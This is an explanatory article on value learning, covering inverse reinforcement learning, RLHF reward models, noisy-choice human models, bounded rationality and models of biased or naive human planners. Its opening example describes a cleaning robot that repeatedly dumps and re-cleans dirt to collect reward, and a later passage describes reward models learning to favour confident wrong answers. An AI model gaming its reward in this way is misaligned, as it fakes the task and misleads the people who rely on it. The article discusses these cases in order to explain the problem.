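# Bounded human rationality in value learning, and the assumption of a complete human value function

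## What value learning assumes about people

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what a person or group values from what they do, choose or say, and act on it. It is appealing because writing values down by hand has often gone badly. For example, if engineers reward a vacuum-cleaning robot for cleaning up dirt, the robot's best policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this example from a standard AI textbook.

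Most value learning systems are designed to learn a human value function, which gives every outcome a number for how good the person thinks it is. Technical papers usually express this as a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action, and these numbers are summed over time. Observers see only behaviour, so to infer values they need a human model, an assumed rule for how a person's values lead to what the person does. The rule is hard to get right because people decide with limited knowledge, time and attention. Researchers also disagree about whether people have a complete value function.

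### From a choice to a value

In an essay on the pitfalls of inferring values from behaviour, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe a woman who walks across town to a café and finds it closed. Most onlookers would conclude that she wanted a drink and did not know the opening hours. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a system assuming she had full knowledge would infer something else, perhaps that she wanted a walk.

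Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts out 90% confident that she wants a drink at the café and 10% confident that she wants a walk. If the observer assumes she knows the café is closed, the chance that she would make the trip is perhaps 1% if she wants a drink and 20% if she wants a walk. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.009 and 0.02, so the probability that she wants a drink falls to 31%. If the observer assumes she doesn't know, the chance that she would make the trip for a drink might be 50%. The products are then 0.45 and 0.02, and the probability that she wants a drink rises to 96%. Her walk and the observer's starting probabilities are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the human model.

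In general form the calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(D | R, h)

Here R is a candidate reward function, D is the observed behaviour and h is the human model. P(R) is the prior, or how plausible the candidate was before the behaviour was observed, and P(D | R, h) is the probability that a person with those values would behave that way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each candidate's product by the sum of the products for all candidates gives the posterior, which is the probability of that candidate given the behaviour.

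In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir show how a machine can infer an expert's reward function by observing the expert's actions one at a time. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward rather than, for instance, exploring, and that the expert's policy stays the same throughout. The second assumption lets them treat the actions as independent and multiply their probabilities. Their prior over rewards depends on the task. It is uniform where nothing is known, or concentrated near zero where most states probably matter little. They prove that if the machine then has to act for the expert, it does best by following the optimal policy for the average reward function under the posterior.

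### Demonstrations, comparisons and cooperation

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that this behaviour is optimal. A reward function is a solution if, in every state, the observed action yields at least as much long-run reward as any alternative. Many functions meet this condition. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the paper, gives the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore add rules of thumb that favour small rewards and a clear gap between the observed action and the next best one. These rules make the answer usable, but they are not evidence about the person. Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

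Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements. In the basic method, as Lambert (2026) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to compare pairs of its outputs, and use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would judge an output. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The comparisons used in training are coarser than the ones raters enter. One early project collected ratings on an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but kept only which answer was preferred. Lambert remarks that the RLHF literature seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), although fitting a reward model to choices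 is closely related to inferring a reward function from actions.

Cooperative IRL, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, turns the inference into a two-player game. The human and the robot receive the same payoff, the human's reward, but only the human sees the parameter θ that determines it. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below one third, and the robot knows this and starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. After seeing two staples, the robot treats all values between 0 and one third as equally likely, acts on their average of one sixth, and makes 90 staples.

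A human who thinks ahead will not always make what is worth most to her at that moment. With θ at 0.49, two staples are worth slightly more than one of each. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 47, whereas one of each leads it to make 50 of each, for a total value of 51. She does better by giving up a little immediate value to teach the robot. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot made better estimates after demonstrations chosen to teach than after demonstrations by an expert acting as if alone. Both demonstrators were programs, so the result shows what a rational teacher would gain but not whether people teach this way.

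### Three assumptions

Discussions of these methods often conflate three assumptions about the person. The existence assumption is that she has a value function that is complete (it ranks any two options), transitive (the rankings contain no cycles) and stable (the rankings don't change over the relevant period). The self-knowledge assumption is that she knows this function. The behaviour assumption is that her actions depend on the function according to a rule the designer knows.

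Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. A law student may have had settled values all along but realize only in his third year how little he cares about status. A smoker may know that she would rather stop and still light another cigarette. Someone torn between two careers may have no ranking of them to know or act on.

| Setting | Existence | Self-knowledge | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
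| IRL from demonstrations | One reward function lies behind everything observed | Needed only in the sense that the person acts on it | Optimal, or optimal with some noise |
| RLHF from comparisons | One number for each output, usually shared by all raters | Enough to recognise the better of two outputs | Choices follow the numbers by a fixed rule |
| Cooperative IRL | A static parameter | Complete from the first move | The person plays an optimal or noisily optimal strategy |

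Only cooperative IRL states the self-knowledge assumption outright. Its formal definition calls θ a static parameter that the human alone observes, and the mathematics depends on this. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the human's full information to reduce the computation needed to solve the game by an exponential factor, and the same step removes the requirement that she act rationally. This slightly relaxes the assumption about behaviour but relies more heavily on the assumption of self-knowledge, and critics object that people do not know their reward function in this way. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work also assumed the human can see what the robot currently believes about her. Its method has her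 estimate those beliefs instead and lets her choose imperfectly, but her choices must still be reasonably reliable, since near-random choices do not distinguish one set of values from another.

Designers most often leave unstated the part of the existence assumption that says human values are stable. Lambert traces this stability assumption to the origins of reinforcement learning in control engineering, where the same state and action always return the same reward. He notes that human preferences drift, and may change even while a rater works through a long series of comparisons that the training procedure treats as independent. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise criticises current methods for fine-tuning language models for treating preferences as homogeneous and static.

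### What the expected-utility axioms require and deliver

The usual justification for assuming that people have a value function is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It is about preferences between gambles, which assign a probability to each outcome, and it rests on four axioms.

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
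- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when the same chance of the same third outcome replaces part of each.

Anyone who satisfies all four conditions acts as if she had a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and preferred whichever gamble has the higher probability-weighted average. Suppose a concert is assigned 1 and an evening at home 0. If she finds a film for certain exactly as good as a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of staying home, the film gets 0.7. Her preferences determine every number once the zero and unit are chosen, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

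The theorem also holds in reverse, so anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. A designer who assumes a value function therefore also assumes complete and transitive preferences, even if unstated. Any two numbers can be ordered, so the function cannot leave two options unranked. It cannot represent cyclic preferences either, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) than u(C), and u(C) than u(A).

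None of this shows that people meet the axioms. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a person choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. The authors call this a preferential gap. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to move, but with a preferential gap she may still have no preference.

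The usual way of collecting comparisons hides such gaps. Raters generally have to pick an answer, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) stresses, and cannot report that two answers are incomparable. A "tie" button, where there is one, records indifference instead. The paper adds that forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look boundedly rational, because her answers are erratic where she has no ranking, and the analyst mistakes the missing ranking for error. The analyst then concludes that the behaviour assumption has failed, when in fact the existence assumption has.

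A reward function also requires assumptions beyond the theorem's axioms. The axioms describe preferences at one moment and do not require them to last. They also do not imply that the value of a whole history is the sum of the values of its steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of keeping a promise, which has value because the promise was made earlier. A step-by-step reward can capture that value only if the description of the present state includes the promise.

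One defence of the existence assumption does not require people to obey the axioms. In the discussion under his 2018 post *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggests imagining a ranking of every possible sequence of actions and taking as the person's utility function one that makes the top sequence optimal. Contradictory everyday choices do not undermine this defence. But it still assumes completeness and transitivity, now over whole sequences of actions, and a commenter objected that nobody knows how to define the best ranking without circularity. The defence shows that a utility function could exist even for inconsistent people, but not that their behaviour carries enough information to find it.

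### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and later a Nobel laureate in economics, argued from the 1950s on that real decision-makers cannot do what expected-utility theory describes. They do not know all their options, cannot foresee all the consequences, and lack the time and computing power to compare them. He called decision-making within these limits bounded rationality. He proposed that people satisfice rather than maximise, meaning that they set a standard for what is good enough, look at options one after another, and take the first that meets it. The standard can rise when good options turn up easily and fall when the search takes a long time.

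Satisficing changes what an observer can infer from a choice. Suppose a tenant could view ten flats and signs for the third. An observer who assumes she is a maximiser with full knowledge concludes that the third flat is at least as good to her as each of the others. But if she was satisficing, her choice shows only that the third flat met her standard and the first two did not. It gives no information about the other seven, and she might have signed for a different flat if she had viewed them in another order. She did not need a complete ranking of the flats, only a way to divide them into acceptable and unacceptable.

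Simon did not mean that people maximise with occasional slips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same distinction when they criticise models that treat human choice as optimal choice plus random noise, because the departures from optimal choice that psychologists have documented are systematic. They add that many everyday decision problems are computationally intractable, so even someone who knows her values and tries hard is unlikely to maximise exactly.

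### Imitating people and doing better than they do

How much these assumptions matter depends on what the system is for. Imitation learning aims for a policy similar to the person's own, so nobody has to decide which of her actions were mistakes. Apprenticeship learning aims to perform a task about as well as an expert does. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their method performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A wrong guess about the expert's values does little harm here because the expert's behavior remains the benchmark.

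Shah's post is about a larger aim, which is to infer a utility function that captures what people care about and then have a more capable system pursue it better than they could. He calls this ambitious value learning. Imitation can at best match human performance. To exceed it, a system has to depart from what people do, and it needs a way to tell which departures are improvements. A machine that imitates the woman in the first example walks to a closed café. A machine that has inferred that she wants a drink checks the opening hours, and one that has inferred that she wants a walk may plan her a longer route. These last two machines depart from her behaviour in opposite directions, and they differ only in whether they treat the wasted trip as a mistake.

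RLHF falls between imitation and this larger aim. People find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert observes, so a model trained on comparisons can produce better text than its raters would. But if raters reliably prefer confident wrong answers, the reward model learns to score those answers highly, and nothing in the comparisons marks the preference as an error.

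Improving on human conduct therefore requires a theory of human error, and each proposal contains one, stated or not. A commenter on Shah's post suggested asking people how they would want their lives to go while they worked out what they value, then learning their full values only from lives that went that way. Shah replied that this assumes people can be mistaken in everything they do except saying how they want their lives to go. He thought this theory of error was better than most but could still be wrong. The commenter agreed, adding that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

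## The standard model of noisy choice

Most value learning methods share one human model, the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people usually choose better options over worse ones, and that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with the option's value:

P(a) = exp(β × v(a)) / Σ exp(β × v(b))

Here v(a) is the value of option a, and the sum runs over every option b that the person could have chosen, including a. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose any option, regardless of its value. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, and the person's behaviour approaches that of the perfect maximiser that Ng and Russell assumed.

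With only two options the formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (v(A) − v(B))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B. At β = 1 the person picks A 73% of the time, and at β = 3 she picks it 95% of the time. But a gap of 3 at β = 1 also gives 95%. Her choices depend only on β multiplied by the gap, so we cannot tell from them whether she is careful and has a mild preference or is less careful and has a strong one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) leaves β out of most of its formulas because multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing β.

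If one β applies to every choice, the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling all the values changes neither their order nor the best policy. The ambiguity leads to errors when β varies but the learner treats it as fixed. A tired rater with a β of 1/3 picks the better of two answers 73% of the time when their values differ by 3. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a difference of only 1, because it attributes the effect of her fatigue to a weaker preference.

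### Where the formula comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom under which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) explains that each option then has a positive desirability, and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total. If three dishes have desirabilities of 6, 3 and 1, diners order them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the kitchen runs out of the third, the odds between the first two stay at two to one. Setting desirability equal to exp(β × value) gives the noisy-choice formula. The exponential is an extra assumption, since Luce's axiom does not determine how desirability depends on value.

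Economists derived the same formula in another way. In the random-utility models that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, each option's appeal is its measured value plus a random term, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. β is higher when the spread of the random terms is narrower.

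In economics, the random term often represents factors that matter to the chooser but that the analyst has not measured. For example, a commuter may take a slower bus because she likes its seats, which is not a mistake. Work on value learning usually treats the same term as human error. The formula is equally consistent with both interpretations, but a system that treated the commuter's choice as an error and tried to correct it would put her on a bus she likes less.

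In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the formula from a limit on performance. They suppose that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount, and take the most random pattern of choice consistent with that shortfall. A larger shortfall means a lower β. They call such a person a satisficer, but in a looser sense than Herbert Simon's, since the formula doesn't depend on the order in which she meets the options.

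### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies the model to whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. In this model, a driver takes each possible route with a probability that rises exponentially with the route's total reward, and the method searches for the reward function that makes the observed routes most probable. The denominator of that probability is hard to compute because it sums over every route the driver could have taken. Jeon and colleagues list several ways to approximate it, such as summing over a sample of trajectories. The Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir also assumes noisy choice, but it assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of picking the single best fit.

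Reward models for language models use the two-option form. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, illustrate it with a rater who asked two language models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma", but the rater preferred the other's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. To build a reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single score for each answer. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the rater prefers the first answer.

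Training then adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. With β = 1, if the model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1 point higher than the other, it gives her choice a probability of 73% and the penalty is 0.31. If it scores that answer 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the penalty is 1.31. When the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, this procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

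### Noise and bias

Random errors average out over many comparisons, but systematic ones do not. Suppose A is better than B, but people pick B 60% of the time because it sounds more confident. Under the model, people pick the better option more than half the time for any positive β, so the learner can fit the data only by ranking B above A. A has a 40% chance of being picked when β times the difference in value (A minus B) equals ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41.

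The learner infers that A is worth 0.41 less than B if it assumes β = 1, and 4.1 less if it assumes β = 0.1. Changing β to another positive value changes the size of this gap but not its sign, and more data of the same kind only makes the learner more confident. If β were zero, the learner would ignore the comparisons. A negative β would restore the right order in this case, but it would reverse the order wherever people usually choose correctly. No value of β can represent cyclic preferences.

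### One framework for many kinds of feedback

People reveal what they want in many ways besides comparisons and demonstrations, such as pushing a robot's arm aside, giving the robot instructions or switching it off. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as reward-rational choices, in which the person picks from a set of options and picks better ones more often. To interpret a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify the set of options and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour so that a reward function can be applied to it. The noisy-choice formula then gives the probability that a person with a given reward function would pick each option.

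| Feedback | Options the person chose from | Robot behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have demonstrated | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | Staying put from that moment on, or carrying on as planned |
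| Instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any trajectory that fits the words |

Under this scheme, switching a robot off gives information about a person's values because it is a choice between two options. She could have let the robot carry on, so her pressing the button is evidence that standing still is better than what the robot was about to do. The options she passed over matter for instructions too. A robot that stands still complies with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. A learner that considers the alternative instructions can therefore infer that she wants it to move.

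Because all kinds of feedback have the same mathematical form, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated environments, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The person's choice of feedback can also be informative. If she could have corrected the robot's path but switched the robot off instead, a small correction probably wouldn't have fixed the path.

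When the feedback is a comparison, the designer knows which options the person chose between, but for most other kinds of feedback the designer has to guess them. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences about the reward.

### Copies of an option

The noisy-choice formula treats every option as separate, even when two are practically the same. If A and B are equally good, it predicts that the person picks each half the time. If an exact copy of B is added, the formula gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so A becomes less likely although nothing relevant has changed. This follows from Luce's axiom, which requires the odds between A and the original B to stay even. The copy is as good as B, so it gets an equal share.

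The error also distorts what a learner infers. Suppose the person ignores the copy and still picks A half the time. With β = 1, the formula can produce that result only if A is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than B. The learner therefore infers a preference for A that comes only from the number of copies of B. This problem is common when the options are trajectories, because a robot arm can usually pass an obstacle in countless nearly identical ways, with more of them on one side than on the other.

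Bobu and colleagues tested the prediction with 80 people recruited online, excluding three for inattention. One group chose between equally short paths to the left and right of an obstacle, and picked the left path 47.5% of the time. A second group saw the same paths plus two more on the right, similar to the first. The noisy-choice model predicted that the share choosing left would fall to 23%, but it fell only to 41%. The researchers' own model, which divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths, predicted that the share would stay at 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%. However, the second group had only 37 people, so the data do not rule out a modest effect of the extra paths.

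In RLHF, copies do less damage as long as raters see only two answers at a time. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that Luce's assumption causes no pronounced problem in the usual procedure, where developers fit a reward model to pairs and then optimise against it. The paper warns that the assumption hinders new query formats and learning algorithms, and it gives a case where the learned reward favours GPT-3.5's responses although a large majority of annotators prefer GPT-4's. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a formal requirement that adding a copy of an existing answer should leave the learned reward function unchanged if the comparison data reflect the true win rates between answers. A similar requirement in voting theory says only that the winner must stay the same, but RLHF needs the stronger version because training uses the scores of all the answers.

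### Options the person never considered

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she has not noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use this example to introduce errors about the choice set, the options a person was choosing from. The tenant who signed for the third flat without viewing the other seven would mislead a learner in the same way.

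They studied these errors in simulated grids containing patches of lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from her own choice set, and a robot inferred her reward function while assuming a different set. They measured how much less reward the robot earned than one given her actual choice set. They left out cases where her choice fell outside the set the robot assumed, since the robot could then detect the error and fall back on a safe policy.

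When the best path was in both sets, the errors did little harm on average, with mean losses within 0.04 of zero. The robot did slightly better when it assumed too many options than when it had the correct set. Freedman and colleagues prove that some of these errors cancel out, so that the expected loss is zero, if the person would make the same choice from either set and either set is equally likely to be hers, with the other being the robot's.

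Losses were larger when the robot assumed she could have taken a better path that was unavailable to her. If the robot's set contained all of her real options plus this better one, the mean loss was 0.23. If the set also left out some of her real options, the mean loss rose to 2.06, and the worst case reached 24.7. In one example, the person had only two bad paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot did not know about the other bad path and assumed she had turned down shorter paths with less lava. It therefore concluded that she wanted long paths and lava, when she wanted the opposite.

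Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. But assuming too large a set can also cause errors, as it did in the peanut example. In most of their randomised trials, the robot's policy did not change enough to lose any reward, so the averages reflect a minority of bad cases. The choice sets were also mostly random. In the one test based on a plausible human habit, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal and overlooked one that avoided the lava altogether, and the robot lost 0.67 in reward.

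### What people compare

A learner can know exactly which options the person saw and still be wrong about what she was judging. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, most methods assume that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret, the amount by which the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

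regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps of the clip. V*(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally from then on, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. The regret model replaces reward with regret in the Bradley–Terry formula, so under this model people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

A vehicle is five steps from its goal, and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows it moving two steps closer, and the other shows it moving two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The first clip contains only optimal moves, so its regret is 0. After the second clip the vehicle needs seven more steps, so the journey takes nine steps instead of five and the regret is 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first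 clip.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online participants the rules of a delivery game, with rewards in dollars, and asked them to compare clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average penalty, measured as in reward-model training, was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model assigned people's actual answers a probability of about 57% on (geometric) average, and the summed-reward model about 54%, so regret predicts better but neither predicts well. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there was little data, though both models succeeded with larger samples.

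Summed reward also has a theoretical weakness. If 2 is added to the reward for every step in the example, each step earns 1 instead of losing 1. Clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences do not change, but the best policy is now to drive forever without reaching the goal. The learner therefore cannot determine from answers based on summed reward whether the vehicle should finish its journey. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret would always identify the best policies, but their proof assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks.

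The choice between the summed-reward and regret models matters less for chatbots. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner assumes that preferences based on regret are based on summed reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either model. Most of that training treats each response as a single step, so the two models hardly differ there, but they do differ when people judge long sequences of actions.

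Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's answers closer to the model instead of changing the model. They used the same kind of delivery game and taught everyone the same rewards, so any change in the answers came from how people applied those rewards.

- Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret moved their answers significantly towards the matching model. About 40 people took part in each condition. A real system could not do this, since it would need to know the reward function already.
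- Training people to calculate either quantity also worked, with 10 people in each condition. When the researchers moved trained people to a different game, only the training in summed reward still had a significant effect. They suspect that calculating regret had worn people out.
- Changing the question had smaller effects, with 9 people in each condition. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them towards regret, but not significantly.

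Closer agreement with a model did not always help the learner. Training led people to use summed reward in the original game, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the kind of ambiguity described above. Participants were also given the rewards, so the experiments show that the wording of a question can change how people apply known values, but do not test how people judge by their own values.

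### Setting β for each comparison

A fixed β cannot correct a systematic bias, but a β that varies between comparisons might, if it is low wherever the bias is at work. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model judge how likely it is that each recorded preference reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

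where D is the judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls once D passes it. On their larger dataset they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. An estimate of 0.2 then gives a β of almost 1, while 0.5 gives 0.05 and 0.6 gives 0.002. In practice the formula works much like a filter, keeping comparisons below the threshold and nearly discarding those above it.

Both datasets consist of questions designed to trigger known biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29 biases. A typical question describes Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Horter and colleagues reduced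 each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated all the human ratings by marking the biased answer as preferred in three of every four comparisons.

Three biased labels outweigh one correct label when β is fixed. If β varies between labels, each label's initial effect on the scores is proportional to its β, so the correct answer scores higher when the β of the biased labels is less than a third of the β of the correct one.

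The results fit this reasoning. On CogBias, a model trained with β fixed at 1 answered correctly 1.8% of the time, and other fixed values did about as badly. With β set for each comparison, accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training. On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β. The 49.2% score was 8.3 percentage points higher than the model's score before this training, but with only 21 test questions the improvement was not statistically significant. Accuracy on an unrelated test of truthfulness barely changed.

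How well the method works depends on whether the judge can recognise the bias. Compared with a fixed β, the correct-answer rate rose by over 80 points for the 21 types of bias in CogBias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by 1 point at most for the four types where it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues also tried basing β only on how likely a question was to trigger a bias, ignoring which answer the rater had chosen. On BRU this gave 9.4% correct answers, no better than a fixed β. The judge therefore has to identify which answers are mistaken, not just when people are unreliable.

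That was possible in these experiments because every question had a known correct answer. Horter and colleagues used these answers to construct the labels, choose k and θ, and calibrate the CogBias judge on 20 examples of each bias, reversing its estimates for biases where it was systematically wrong. They recognise that reinterpreting people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend it only where psychologists have established that people reason badly. When someone prefers a blunt answer to a tactful one, there is no known correct answer to check her choice against, and a judge that lowered β for it would be replacing her values with its own.

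## Models of false beliefs, short-sighted planning and limited thinking

The noisy-choice model represents all errors in a decision with one number, β. Several research groups have instead modelled specific causes of error, such as false beliefs, temptation or plans that stop too early. An observer with such a model can treat a regrettable choice as evidence of what the person wanted. Mistakes can even make behaviour more informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a position where a rational person would move away from a hole whatever her values, while an optimist would take the risk and head for the reward she values more.

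### Temptation and false belief

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person by five quantities and infer all of them together:

- p(s), her beliefs, which give a probability to each state the world might be in, such as a shop being open or closed
- U, her utility function
- Y, her type, which fixes whether she discounts the future in an inconsistent way and, if so, whether she foresees it
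- k, how steeply she discounts
- β, the rationality parameter (they write it as α)

The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Suppose k = 1 and someone can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow. The $100 counts in full and the $110 counts for 110/2 = 55, so she takes the $100. If the payments are 30 and 31 days away, they count for 100/31, or 3.23, and 110/32, or 3.44, so she would rather wait for the $110. Nine days before the first payment, both count for 10, and after that she switches to preferring the $100.

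Her preference reverses for any k above 0.1, not just for k = 1, because she then takes the $100 today, while for every k she prefers the $110 when both payments are a month off. Under exponential discounting, the usual assumption in reinforcement learning, each day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. Moving both payments a month later then reduces their values in the same proportion, so her preference never reverses.

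Unlike a sophisticated planner, a naive planner does not foresee her own change of mind. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people looking for lunch (the numbers here are invented). Alice is three steps from a donut shop and five steps from a vegetarian café, and the shorter route to the café passes the donut shop. Donuts are worth 10 to her and the café 24, with k = 1 per step. At the start, the café counts for 24/6 = 4 and the donuts for 10/4 = 2.5, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts count for 10 and the café, now two steps away, for 24/3 = 8, so she goes in.

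Beth has the same values but knows what would happen at that door. For her the short route leads to donuts, which count for 2.5 from where she stands. A seven-step detour that avoids the shop leads to the café, which counts for 24/8 = 3, so she takes the detour. One formula covers both planners:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

This is the value of taking action a in state s, as judged d steps beforehand. It is the action's own discounted utility plus the expected value of what follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the planner expects to take there. Alice predicts a′ as if she will still weigh everything from her present distance, while Beth predicts it with the delay reset to zero, which is how she will actually choose when she arrives.

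An observer who sees only Alice's walk can use the same reasoning to infer her values. Suppose her choices contain no noise and donuts are worth 10 to her. If k is 1, setting out for the café implies that it was worth more than 15 to her, and stopping for donuts implies that it was worth less than 30. If k is 0.1, the same walk implies a value between about 11.5 and 12. The observer therefore has to infer her values and discount rate together. Evans and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule, starting from uniform priors and checking every combination on a grid. For a walk like Alice's, their algorithm infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the café is worth slightly more to her than the donuts.

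False beliefs can also explain a person's behavior. If Beth takes a detour past a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The second explanation requires that she was confident the shop was open and that she values noodles highly. If she doubts that it is open, her walk is not evidence of how much she likes noodles.

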